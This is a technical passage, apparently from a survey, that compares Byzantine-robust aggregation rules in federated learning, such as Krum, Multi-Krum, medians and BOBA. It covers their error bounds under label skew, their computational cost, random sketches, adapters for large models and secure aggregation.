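Krum's limit on the number of neighbours is essential. Suppose each client sends one number, five honest clients send values close to 0, and two attackers send 600 and 100. The mean of all seven values is about 100, and the mean is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. A rule that summed over all clients would therefore choose the attacker at 100. Krum counts only the three nearest neighbours, so that attacker scores about 30,000, the honest clients score almost zero, and Krum chooses an honest client.

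The number n − f − 2 comes from the proof. Scoring each client on that many neighbours leaves out f + 1 of the other clients, at least one of which must be honest. Every neighbour that counts towards an honest client's score, even a malicious one, is therefore no farther away than some honest client. This keeps honest clients' scores small, so a malicious gradient can be selected only if it is also close to honest gradients.

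### Krum's guarantee and the number of parameters

The original guarantee assumes that all clients have identically distributed data. Let σ be the sampling noise per parameter, so that a typical noise vector has length √d·σ. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the expected output is within η·√d·σ of the true gradient, where

η² = 2·[n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

If this distance is smaller than the length of the true gradient, the update points downhill on average. With 115 clients and f = 16, as in BOBA's MNIST experiment, η is about 29, so the noise must be less than 1/29 as long as the gradient. If the noise from a single example is as long as the gradient, each client needs a batch of about 860 examples. The gradient also shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the guarantee holds only until the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat.

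For a fixed σ, the bound grows with √d. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) explain in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* how an attacker can exploit this. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, distance-based rules don't detect a shift equal in length to the whole noise vector. An attacker can put that entire shift into a single parameter, where it is 1,000 times the usual noise.

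Projecting onto the true honest subspace would remove nearly all of this change, because a single parameter's axis is almost perpendicular to the few unrelated directions that span the subspace. But BOBA's error bound also grows with √d if the noise per parameter stays the same, because the bound contains ε, the length of the whole noise vector.

### Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum uses one client's gradient and discards the rest. When there are no attackers, it can take up to n times as many steps as plain averaging, according to El-Mhamdi and colleagues. Multi-Krum instead averages the m gradients with the smallest scores.

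Blanchard and colleagues originally proposed running Krum m times and removing the winner each time, which requires 2f + 2 < n − m. They left open whether the server could safely choose all m gradients from one set of scores. El-Mhamdi and colleagues define Multi-Krum as this faster version, with m = n − f − 2 and n ≥ 2f + 3, and present a proof that it is as resilient as Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives a bound for a slightly adapted version that works whenever f < n/2. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues call their result in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although El-Mhamdi and colleagues and the 2022 paper had already given guarantees under other definitions.

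Bulyan adds a filter for each parameter, which closes the gap that the attacker above exploited:

1. The server collects m gradients by Krum-style selection.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the m values.
3. It averages the m − 2f values closest to that median.

In the version of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, m is n − 2f − 2, which leaves n − 4f − 2 values for each parameter. At least one value has to remain, so Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3. With seven clients, it tolerates one attacker, while Krum tolerates two. BOBA's AG-News experiment had 54 attackers among 214 clients. Bulyan would need at least 219 clients to tolerate that many attackers, and Bao and He did not test Bulyan.

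### The two medians

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The geometric median is the point v that minimizes

‖g₁ − v‖ + … + ‖gₙ − v‖.

Unlike Krum, the geometric median doesn't select a client. Every gradient pulls on it with equal force, regardless of distance, so a minority of attackers can't move it arbitrarily far.

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can behave very differently on skewed data. Suppose three classes have the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and equal numbers of clients hold each class. Two thirds of the values for every parameter are zero, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). This matches no mixture of the classes, and the model doesn't change. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the correct mean.

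### Near other gradients or near their subspace

Distance-based rules such as Krum favour gradients that are close to others. Projection keeps the part of each gradient that lies in the honest subspace, regardless of its distance from other gradients. It can therefore preserve an unusual gradient from a client with rare data, provided that gradient lies in the subspace. It can also remove the part of an attacker's gradient that lies outside the subspace, even when the gradient is close to those of many clients.

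The seven-client example shows both cases. The table gives the distance between each rule's output and the honest mean, (0.5, 0.5, 0), for four vectors that both attackers might send. Multi-Krum keeps n − f = 5 gradients, BOBA has exact server gradients and uses p_min = −0.5, and ties go to the lowest-numbered client:

| Rule | (0.5, 0.5, 10) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) | (5, −4, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
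| Plain average | 2.86 | 0.26 | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| Krum | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Multi-Krum | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Geometric median | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Projection onto the honest line, then averaging | 0 | 0 | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| BOBA, both stages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Multi-Krum handles the attack at height 10 perfectly without trusted data, which BOBA needs to avoid fitting its line to the attackers. At height 0.9, Multi-Krum keeps both attackers and drops the two honest clients that have only one class, which are at the ends of the segment. Each attacker scores 1.745 because the other attacker is at distance zero, and this is just below the 1.75 that each dropped client scores. Projection gets this case right because those two clients lie on the honest line and the attackers don't.

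Distance works better than projection, however, against the gradient (5, −4, 0). Multi-Krum drops it because it is far from every honest client's gradient, whereas BOBA has to rely on its test of class proportions.

As with DnC, the symmetry of the honest clients preserves the class balance when a rule drops both ends of the line.

### Selection bias

With less symmetrical data, that balance can fail even when every client is honest, as in the earlier example of clients holding +1 and −1. Bao and He use a version with groups of unequal size. Take 12 honest clients, of which seven send +1 and five send −1. The true mean is

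(7 − 5) / 12 = 1/6.

With f = 3, Krum counts seven neighbours. A client at +1 has six neighbours at distance zero and one at distance 2, so its score is 4. A client at −1 has four neighbours at distance zero and three at distance 2, so its score is 12. Krum therefore returns +1, an error of 5/6. Both medians also return +1.

Multi-Krum does better but is still biased. If it keeps nine clients, it averages the seven at +1 with two of the five at −1 and returns 5/9. BOBA keeps all 12 and returns their mean, 1/6, provided the two class gradients estimated from its trusted examples are +1 and −1.

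Krum can favor the same group in every round. If the seven clients hold pictures of cats and the five hold pictures of dogs, Krum trains the model only on cats, and the model ends up classifying every picture as a cat.

Bao and He also placed the two groups in a plane, around (1, 0) and (0, 1), and added three attackers at many positions. The attackers could push Krum and both medians far from the true mean in every direction, even perpendicular to the line through the two groups, where honest clients barely differ. BOBA's error was close to zero perpendicular to that line and limited along it.

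### Where distance-based rules have the advantage

Krum needs only n, f and the gradients, so the server doesn't have to collect labelled examples, keep them representative of the clients' data or choose a rank. Krum can run even when the server has no trusted X-rays of a rare disease, although it may well reject updates from the one hospital that has cases. It also doesn't depend on the number of classes, so it applies unchanged to language models.

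Distance-based rules also work best without skew, which is when BOBA's singular-value condition fails. Suppose all five honest clients in the seven-client example have equal shares of the two classes and send (0.5, 0.5, 0). Krum, Multi-Krum and both medians return exactly this vector whatever the two attackers do.

Even when the data isn't skewed and the server has found the right line, attackers at (1, 0, 0) or (1.5, −0.5, 0) pass BOBA's test and shift the average by 0.20 or 0.40, the same as with skewed data. This happens because BOBA allows for differences between honest clients whether or not those differences exist.

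### BOBA's main experiments

Bao and He compared BOBA with ten other aggregation rules. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST for 100 rounds, a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 rounds, and a small recurrent network on AG-News for 200 rounds. Most honest clients had data from only one or two classes. About 13% of the clients were Byzantine on the image datasets and 25% on AG-News.

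Each rule faced the same three attacks as before: random vectors, sign-flipping and small coordinated changes. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack hurt each rule most, in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.8 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 42.4 | 7.7 | 55.2 |
| Krum | 42.4 | 34.7 | 65.7 |
| Geometric median | 78.0 | 42.0 | 76.2 |
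| Multi-Krum | 89.2 | 54.8 | 77.0 |
| BOBA | 90.5 | 68.2 | 87.9 |

Multi-Krum was the strongest alternative on all three datasets. BOBA beat it by 1.3 points on MNIST, 13.4 on CIFAR-10 and 10.9 on AG-News.

Almost all of BOBA's lead over Multi-Krum comes from sign-flipping. Against random vectors, the two rules were within 0.1 points of each other on every dataset. Against the small coordinated changes, BOBA led by 0.6 points on MNIST, 4.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on AG-News. Plain averaging, which has no defence, also beat Multi-Krum against these changes on all three datasets.

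Under sign-flipping, Multi-Krum's results varied much more between runs than BOBA's. Its standard deviation was 15.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 18.7 on AG-News, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 for BOBA. With ten runs, the standard error of Multi-Krum's mean is about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on AG-News. BOBA's lead is nearly three standard errors on CIFAR-10 but slightly less than two on AG-News, so the exact size of the lead is less clear than the consistency of BOBA's results.

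One possible reason for the variation is that skew can hide the attackers. On CIFAR-10 they all send −20 times the honest mean, which is 21 times the mean's length away from it. As the model improves, the mean can become short while clients with different classes still pull strongly in different directions. By a rough calculation, the attackers begin to score better than typical honest clients once the mean is about a twentieth as long as the distance from it to a typical client. If Multi-Krum then keeps 99 gradients, including all 15 attackers, its output is about

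(84 − 15 · 20) / 99 ≈ −2.2

times the honest mean, so the model moves uphill.

Without attackers, overall accuracy conceals part of the difference between the rules. Bao and He therefore also measured recall, the share of a class's test examples that the model labels correctly. They compared each class's recall with that of a model trained by plain averaging and recorded the largest drop. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent and then this drop in points:

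| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.7 / 75.4 | 19.7 / 81.4 | 82.9 / 10.3 |
| Krum | 42.4 / 93.9 | 32.6 / 80.8 | 65.6 / 89.9 |
| Geometric median | 90.2 / 6.1 | 69.9 / 4.1 | 88.3 / 0.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.3 / 20.1 | 69.7 / 9.4 | 88.0 / 5.3 |
| BOBA | 90.5 / 4.5 | 69.6 / 2.6 | 88.3 / 0.4 |

On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum and BOBA have nearly the same accuracy (69.7% and 69.6%), but Multi-Krum's worst-affected class loses 9.4 points of recall, compared with 2.6 for BOBA's. Krum's drops of 80 to 94 points mean that its models could barely recognize at least one class. When there are no attackers, the geometric median treats classes almost as evenly as BOBA does, as the three-class example would suggest, but it is much easier to attack.

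### How far the experiments support BOBA

None of the three attacks targets BOBA, so the "worst case" is only the worst of those three, and an attack designed against BOBA might narrow its lead. The models are also small: the recurrent network has 32 hidden units, and plain averaging without attackers reaches only 70.2% on CIFAR-10.

BOBA also had trusted examples, which Krum and the medians lacked, but trusted data alone doesn't explain its results. Only two of the other rules used such data to filter clients. One rejects the clients whose individual updates give the highest loss on the server's examples, and on CIFAR-10 it fell to 23.3% under sign-flipping. The other rejects clients according to how they affect the averaged model's loss. It reached 68.3% under sign-flipping, close to BOBA's 68.8%, but only 10.0% against random vectors.

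For a fairer comparison, Bao and He gave the data to the strongest of the other rules on MNIST by mixing in the server's own gradient:

(1 − λ) · (the rule's output) + λ · (the mean of the server's class gradients).

Some rules improved for some values of λ, but none beat the best unassisted rule. The extra gradient is a weak way to use the data because it doesn't identify attackers or correct the class balance among the clients that a rule keeps. A better test would first apply BOBA's check of class proportions to the clients, then run Multi-Krum on those that pass.

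In another MNIST experiment, Bao and He let clients take several local steps before sending an update. BOBA again did best under two kinds of attack, so the local steps apparently didn't bend the updates away from the subspace enough to matter.

There is less evidence from other groups. *FUSE* ran BOBA independently, but the CIFAR-10 results described earlier compare two versions of BOBA, not BOBA with Krum. SpectralKrum, which adds projection to a Krum-style rule and uses no trusted data, never did better than Multi-Krum. The evidence that projection works better than distance-based rules therefore comes mainly from BOBA's own experiments, which use trusted examples to determine where the subspace search begins.

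### Recent error bounds

Newer theory describes a rule by a single number, its robustness coefficient κ. Bareilles and colleagues define it as the worst possible value of

(squared distance from the output to the honest mean) / (average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean),

over all sets of n gradients and every choice of which n − f are honest. A coefficient of 4 means that the error can be twice the typical honest spread. Under label skew, that spread includes the differences in class proportions.

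No rule that uses only the received gradients can have κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. If the clients sending 1 are malicious, the honest clients all send 0, so any rule with a finite κ must return 0. If the clients sending 1 are instead honest and f of the clients sending 0 are malicious, the rule receives the same gradients and still returns 0, but the honest mean is f/(n − f). Dividing the squared error by the variance of the honest gradients gives f/(n − 2f).

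*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had bounded Krum's coefficient by 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). Bareilles and colleagues reduce the factor of 6 to about 5.83, and give lower bounds and a range for Multi-Krum. With the client numbers from BOBA's experiments, their formulas give:

| Rule | n = 115, f = 16 (MNIST, CIFAR-10) | n = 214, f = 60 (AG-News) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Krum | 1.36 to 6.95 | 2.21 to 9.55 |
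| Multi-Krum, keeping n − f | 0.77 to 3.23 | 2.55 to 6.91 |

The upper limit on Multi-Krum's coefficient is never worse than Krum's, which agrees with the experiments. But the two ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove that Multi-Krum's true coefficient is smaller.

Krum's selection bias also appears in this theory. With f = 0 and 12 clients, the lower bound for Krum is 10/14, or about 0.71. The clients at +1 and −1 match this bound exactly, since their squared error of 25/36 divided by their average squared spread of 35/36 is 10/14. The bound approaches one as the number of clients grows, so even with no attackers, Krum's squared error can be nearly as large as the average squared spread of the honest clients.

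A numerical example shows how much strong skew weakens these guarantees. Suppose ten class gradients are perpendicular and have length one, every client has two classes in equal shares, and the classes are balanced overall. The honest mean has length 0.32, and the average squared distance from it is 0.4. With κ = 1.36, the smallest value possible for Krum on MNIST, the guarantee allows an error of

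√(1.36 · 0.4) ≈ 0.74,

more than twice the length of the gradient that the server is trying to estimate. The minimum coefficient of 0.19 would allow an error of 0.28, barely less than the gradient's length.

Over a whole training run, such errors leave a floor that more rounds cannot remove. Ruan and colleagues assume that the average squared distance between the clients' gradients and their mean is at most G² + B² times the mean's squared length. They show that the average squared gradient then falls to a level of order

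(κσ² + κG²) / (1 − κB²),

where σ² now bounds the squared length of one client's sampling noise. They prove matching lower bounds, so a cleverer analysis can't reduce the floor for rules described only by κ. The formula also requires κB² to be below one, since otherwise the aggregation error could cancel the gradient completely.

Momentum removes the floor's noise term but not the term caused by skew, because each client sends a running average of its past gradients, which smooths out sampling noise but doesn't change the client's class proportions. Momentum should be compatible with BOBA for the same reason. If every client uses the same averaging weights and its class proportions stay fixed, its expected running average is still a mixture of the classes' running averages. The server could compute those class averages from its trusted examples and use them as the corners of the simplex.

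BOBA has no finite κ, because in the example with identical data two attackers move its output by 0.20 even though the honest spread is zero. Its guarantee bounds the damage in terms of the distance to the class gradients, which the server knows from its examples. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods based on trust scores because these typically need clean server data, which is often unavailable. Their lower bounds therefore don't rule out BOBA's better results under skew.

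### Newer rules for skewed data

Several methods are designed to make the clients' gradients more alike before a distance-based rule is applied. One of them, bucketing, averages random groups of gradients. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that groups of two can halve the tolerable share of attackers from 50% to 25%, because each attacker may contaminate a different pair. In the AG-News experiment, 25.2% of clients were attackers, and the accuracy of Multi-Krum with bucketing fell to 9.3% under sign-flipping. On CIFAR-10, with only 13% attackers, its accuracy still fell to 24.3%.

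Nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each gradient with an average of those closest to it, also has a limit. Wang and colleagues cite a result that it improves a rule with coefficient κ when the share of attackers is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one in nine.

Wang and colleagues' rule ignores any gradient more than τ from the current estimate, whereas centred clipping shortens such a gradient but still lets it affect the result. In their illustration, ten honest clients are scattered around (0, 0) and nine attackers around (10, 10). A rule equivalent to centred clipping settles at a biased point even if it starts from the true mean, while the new rule converges to the true mean. They report that the new rule did better than competing rules in most of their tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

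BOBA's trimmed loss also stops counting distant gradients, but it measures their distance from a subspace instead of a point. A radius around a point has to be large enough to cover the skew among honest clients. In the seven-client example, the formula in the new rule's theory gives τ = 0.79 at the true mean, slightly more than the honest clients' distance of 0.71. The radius is the same in every direction, so two attackers at (0.5, 0.5, 0.75) would also be included and would shift the result by 0.21. Projection onto the honest line would remove this shift.

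PRODIGY, a rule by Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, treats excessive similarity as suspicious. It multiplies two scores for each client:

- The proximity score is high if the client is close to others. It ignores the f − 1 nearest neighbours, so that colluding attackers can't vouch for one another, and the f farthest.
- The dissimilarity score is high if the client and its f − 1 nearest neighbours differ from one another, relative to the length of their mean.

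The server drops the f clients with the lowest products and averages the rest, weighted by their products. In the seven-client example, two attackers who send the same vector have a dissimilarity score of zero, so they lose all influence. This fixes the weakness that let them past Multi-Krum at height 0.9, although they could respond by sending slightly different vectors.

Ergisi and colleagues tested the rule with 10 to 100 clients, up to 30% of them Byzantine, on strongly label-skewed CIFAR-10 data and on handwriting from different people. They report that the rule had better worst-case results than prominent robust rules and didn't need any server data.

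The rule can still favour the majority class. Take the 12 clients at +1 and −1 again, with f = 3, and add a little noise so that their dissimilarity scores are positive and roughly equal. The squared distances that count add up to about 8 for a client at +1 and 16 for a client at −1, so the minority's weights are half as large. The server also drops three of the five minority clients. The result is about

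(7 · 2 − 2 · 1) / (7 · 2 + 2 · 1) = 0.75,

farther from the true mean of 1/6 than Multi-Krum's 5/9.

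## What does the method cost, and does it scale to large models?

BOBA does less arithmetic than Krum when there are many more clients than classes. Computing the squared distance between two gradients of length d takes about d operations, so comparing all pairs of n clients takes about n²d. A truncated SVD with c classes takes about cnd. Bao and He multiply this by the number of SVDs per round, which averaged between 3.2 and 4.8 in their experiments. On MNIST, 3.3 SVDs with ten classes take about 33nd operations, compared with 115nd for Krum.

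Bao and He treat the numbers of classes and SVDs as small constants, so they describe BOBA's number of operations as equal in order to that of plain averaging, which takes nd operations. The table gives rough counts for the MNIST experiment, which has 115 clients and ten classes. The last column assumes a much larger model with the same numbers of clients, classes and SVDs.

| | 200,000 parameters | 7 billion parameters |
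|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 8.1 × 10¹¹ |
| One truncated SVD | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹² |
| BOBA, 3.3 SVDs | 7.6 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹³ |
| All pairwise distances | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 9.3 × 10¹³ |
| Memory for all gradients, at 4 bytes per number | 92 MB | 3.2 TB |

BOBA's SVDs take little computation even for the larger model. They need fewer operations than a single client uses to compute a gradient on 1,000 tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

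Memory is the harder problem. A server that only averages can add each gradient to a running total and then delete it, but BOBA has to keep all the gradients because it uses them again at every refit. Keeping momentum on the server takes still more memory. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) gives the server's memory as 2(n + 1)d numbers for a method that stores a running average for each client, which would be 6.5 TB for the larger model.

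### Working from inner products

The server can avoid holding everything at once. If X is the centred gradient matrix, the n × n matrix XᵀX contains the inner products of all pairs of centred gradients. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values σₖ², its eigenvectors are the vₖ, and the singular directions follow from

uₖ = Xvₖ / σₖ.

BOBA needs only the inner products among the n client gradients and the c server gradients to choose its subspace, measure residuals and calculate class proportions. It outputs a weighted sum of the client gradients, with weights that add up to one. The inner product of two gradients is the sum of their layers' inner products, so the server can load one layer of every gradient at a time and add that layer's contribution to the matrix of inner products. The server then computes the weighted sum in a second pass through the layers.

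For the MNIST network, the inner products take about 125² · 200,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁹ operations. That is about four times as many as 3.3 truncated SVDs take, but the server computes the inner products only once. Each refit then needs only the eigenvectors of a 99 × 99 matrix, however large the model is.

### Random sketches

A sketch shortens each gradient g from d numbers to q before the server compares it with others. In a simple version, the server draws a q × d matrix S with random entries of ±1/√q and replaces g with Sg. The squared length of Sg equals ‖g‖² on average, and the error shrinks as q grows. With q = 4,096, the error is typically about 2%.

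The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a map approximately preserves the distances between a given set of points, with high probability. The required q grows with the logarithm of the number of points and doesn't depend on d. Roughly 6,000 numbers per gradient are enough to keep all 6,555 squared distances among 115 clients within 10% of their original values, with 99% probability.

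Sketches also preserve inner products, but less precisely. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026) bound the error in the inner product of two vectors u and v by a multiple of ‖u‖·‖v‖, the product of their lengths, so perpendicular vectors may not stay perpendicular after sketching. They contrast these sketches with keeping a random subset of the coordinates, as DnC does, which doesn't reliably preserve lengths.

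The lemma is enough for Krum, which uses only the distances between pairs of clients' gradients, but not for subspace fitting. A residual is the distance from a gradient to a point that no client sent and that changes with every refit.

A stronger result does carry over. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, use a subspace embedding theorem, which covers every vector in the span of n gradients at once. It guarantees that squared lengths change by at most a fraction ρ, with probability at least 1 − p, if

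q ≥ (18/ρ²) · (n + 2 ln(2/p)).

They apply it only to distance-based rules, but residuals from any subspace built from the gradients also lie in that span. The sketch therefore changes the trimmed loss of every such subspace by at most a fraction ρ. The subspace that minimizes the sketched loss has a true loss of at most (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the minimum. With 115 clients, ten server gradients, ρ = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the server needs about 9,800 numbers per gradient, and this factor is 3.

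*Projection-Cost-Preserving Sketches* (Musco and Musco, 2020) describes a related property, which concerns a matrix's total distance from every subspace of a given dimension. This property is enough to fit a subspace to a fixed set of gradients, but BOBA's trimming also needs the individual residuals, which a guarantee on the total doesn't cover.

Sketching makes the projection slightly inexact. In the seven-client example, the attackers' height of 10 is perpendicular to the honest line. With q = 4,096, an error of about 10/64 ≈ 0.16 would typically appear along the line and shift the average by about 0.04. At a height of 1,000, the error would be about 16, but BOBA's test of class proportions would then reject the attackers.

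The server must also keep S secret until the gradients arrive, because an attacker who knows S can craft a gradient that the sketch doesn't reveal. For example, if the sketch recorded only the sum of two gradient entries, an attacker could send (1000, −1000) and its sketch would be zero. Zuo and colleagues note that the server can draw a new matrix in each round. Shestakov and colleagues avoid the problem by having clients send only sketches, so the server never receives the hidden part. But the server must then reconstruct the update from sketches. When the sketches are a tenth of the original size, reconstruction multiplies a gradient's average squared length by about 11, so their theory requires much smaller training steps.

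### How much time sketching saves

Zuo and colleagues tested sketched versions of existing rules with 50 clients, unevenly distributed classes and q = 4,096. These results are for 30% attackers who sent random vectors:

| Rule and dataset | Server time, seconds | Best accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, CIFAR-10 | 7.89 → 0.07 | 63.1 → 67.2 |
| Krum, TinyImageNet | 8.71 → 0.18 | 32.2 → 31.7 |
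| Geometric median, TinyImageNet | 2.95 → 0.25 | 54.3 → 54.4 |
| Bulyan, TinyImageNet | 9.05 → 0.22 | 50.8 → 46.0 |

Bulyan's loss of accuracy may say little about sketching, since its guarantee would require 63 clients for 15 attackers.

The large speedups probably come from replacing a slow series of comparisons with one large matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. The sketch itself takes more operations than Krum. Zuo and colleagues use a matrix in which one entry in eight is nonzero, so each parameter contributes to about 512 sketch entries. Sketching 50 gradients then takes about 512 · 50 · d operations, ten times Krum's 50² · d. The exact matrix of inner products can also be computed with a single matrix multiplication, and it would have been a stronger baseline.

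The same applies to subspace fitting. By the embedding theorem, q is more than 18 times n, so a dense sketch takes more arithmetic than the exact inner products. A sketch saves arithmetic only if its matrix is very sparse or has a structure that allows fast multiplication. For example, CountSketch, which Shestakov and colleagues mention, adds each parameter to only one sketch entry. Sketches do save memory during the refits, since 9,800 numbers take only 39 kB.

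### A faster spectral filter

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, use sketches to speed up spectral filtering, which removes clients that stand out along the leading direction. Their algorithm, RandEigen, works as follows:

1. It sketches each gradient down to 100 · ln d numbers.
2. It estimates the leading direction by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the covariance matrix of the sketches.
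3. It removes each client with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that direction.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the largest eigenvalue stops changing, subject to limits on the number of passes and removals.
5. It averages the original gradients of the remaining clients.

With the stopping rule, the server doesn't need to know the variance of the honest updates in advance. In image tests with 100 clients and about 260,000 parameters, RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per training step, compared with about 37 seconds for earlier filters. Those filters split the parameters into blocks of 1,000 to save memory. RandEigen was 15 times as fast at that block size and more than 300 times as fast at a block size of about 9,000.

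The method is compared with filters that build a covariance matrix over the parameters. With 100 clients, a 100 × 100 matrix of inner products between their gradients would give exactly the same leading direction as the covariance matrix, with less arithmetic than the sketch, which has about 1,250 numbers per gradient.

RandEigen's accuracy results are stronger evidence in its favour. An attack called HiDRA exploits the division into blocks. With 20% attackers, accuracy on MNIST fell to about 10% with the earlier filters but stayed at 93.4% with RandEigen. Lee and colleagues also used 20 clients to fine-tune BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences. Under HiDRA, accuracy was 92.7% with RandEigen, compared with 43.7% and 47.1% with the earlier filters. Without an attack, RandEigen's accuracy was two percentage points lower than that of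 plain averaging.

RandEigen's proven bound is much weaker than these results. When one client in twelve is malicious, the bound allows an error of about 116 times the honest gradients' standard deviation in the direction where they vary most, and it gets looser as the share of attackers falls. None of this carries over to BOBA's guarantee, because RandEigen preserves and cuts a single direction, while BOBA has to keep c − 1 of them.

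### Language models

In language modelling, every vocabulary entry is a class, so there are usually far more classes than clients and, by the label-skew argument, no low-rank structure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, BOBA would also need at least 100,000 guaranteed honest clients and a trusted gradient for every entry. BOBA's central assumption also fails because the same word appears in different contexts in different clients' text.

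Coarser components, such as the languages or topics of the texts, might work. Eight languages would give at most seven dimensions, and trusted examples of each would be easy to find. But the text in each language would have to be similar across clients, and French medical notes, for example, don't resemble French contracts.

Adding five topics would give 40 combinations and up to 39 dimensions. With f = 16 and 16 actual attackers, each combination would have to appear in the data of at least 17 honest clients. If each client had text from two combinations, that would require at least 340 honest clients. So the approach is plausible only for a few broad categories, which the server would have to know in advance.

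### Low-rank adapters and training over the internet

Adapters reduce the memory needed to store gradients. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a client keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer and rank 8, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to 65,536. If the adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model have 20 million parameters in total, 115 gradients take up 9.2 GB instead of 3.2 TB.

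LoRA doesn't provide the shared subspace that BOBA needs, because the rank of BA limits how each client can change a layer, not how clients differ from each other. If every client computes one gradient at the same A and B, the mixture argument applies to the adapter parameters as it does to any others, with the same number of components. If clients take several local steps, their updates no longer lie exactly in the subspace, as before. Clients can also end up representing the same change with different parameters. For example, A = B = 1 and A = B = −1 have the same product.

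As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of BOBA, or of any other filter that uses an SVD to fit a subspace across clients, on federated fine-tuning with adapters or on language-model training over the internet.

The closest method that uses adapters is Horus, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*. The server computes the singular values of each client's A matrix and scores the client by how unusual their distribution is. The score does not depend on the direction or scale of A, so reversing the matrix's sign or multiplying it by 1,000 leaves the score unchanged. The method therefore relies on a later step that gives less weight to updates out of line with the global direction. The experiments used convolutional and recurrent networks, not language models.

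Recent defences for language models use other signals. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a classifier to recognize malicious adapter updates and tests it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 20% to 50% of clients malicious. *FedLNS* (2026) screens clients by the parameters of the model's normalization layers, partly because existing robust rules must process the full update.

*SENTINEL* (2026) describes a check based on moving averages for training in which each machine holds only some of the layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. The paper tests the check on a Llama-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, with two malicious machines among the eight at each stage. A filter on gradients would miss attacks on the activations, which the paper finds as threatening as attacks on gradients. BOBA would also have only 8 − 2 · 2 = 4 guaranteed honest gradients per stage,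 enough for at most four mixture components.

### Secure aggregation hides the gradients

Many federated systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates. Suppose three clients hold 2, 3 and 4 and agree on random masks of 50, −20 and −30, which sum to zero. They send 52, −17 and −26. The server gets the correct sum, 9, but an SVD of the masked values would reveal only the masks. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (2024) explains that robust rules need to see individual updates to remove outliers, while private aggregation has to conceal those updates.

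One compromise is to reveal only the distances between clients' updates. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020) does this with a protocol called BREA, in which clients split their updates into coded shares and compute pairwise distances from the shares. The server recovers the distances, selects clients with Multi-Krum, and requests the sum of the selected updates. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) uses a similar approach.

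These distances also contain enough information to fit a subspace. If Dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between clients i and j, the inner product of their centred gradients is

−½ · (Dᵢⱼ − mean of row i − mean of row j + overall mean).

If three clients have the values 2, 3 and 4, the squared distance between the first and third is 4, and the formula gives −½ · (4 − 5/3 − 5/3 + 4/3) = −1. This equals the product of their centred values, −1 and 1.

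A server could therefore run BOBA under such a protocol if it submitted its own class gradients as if they came from extra clients. Neither paper proposes this, and the server would still learn each client's class proportions. The clients would also have to compute a weighted sum with fractional and possibly negative weights, but these protocols use whole numbers in a limited range. *FORTA* (2025) notes that a small range risks errors and a large one adds overhead.

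Communication can be a greater obstacle. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) puts communication per client at order dn² when updates are shared in a way that exposes cheating. For the small MNIST network, dn² numbers would be about 10.6 GB per client, compared with 0.8 MB for the gradient itself.

Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, reduce the overhead by using two servers that don't collude. They sketch the gradients before the encrypted comparison, which reduces the computation by a factor of 25 to 35. One server learns only each gradient's length and its angle to a single trusted gradient.

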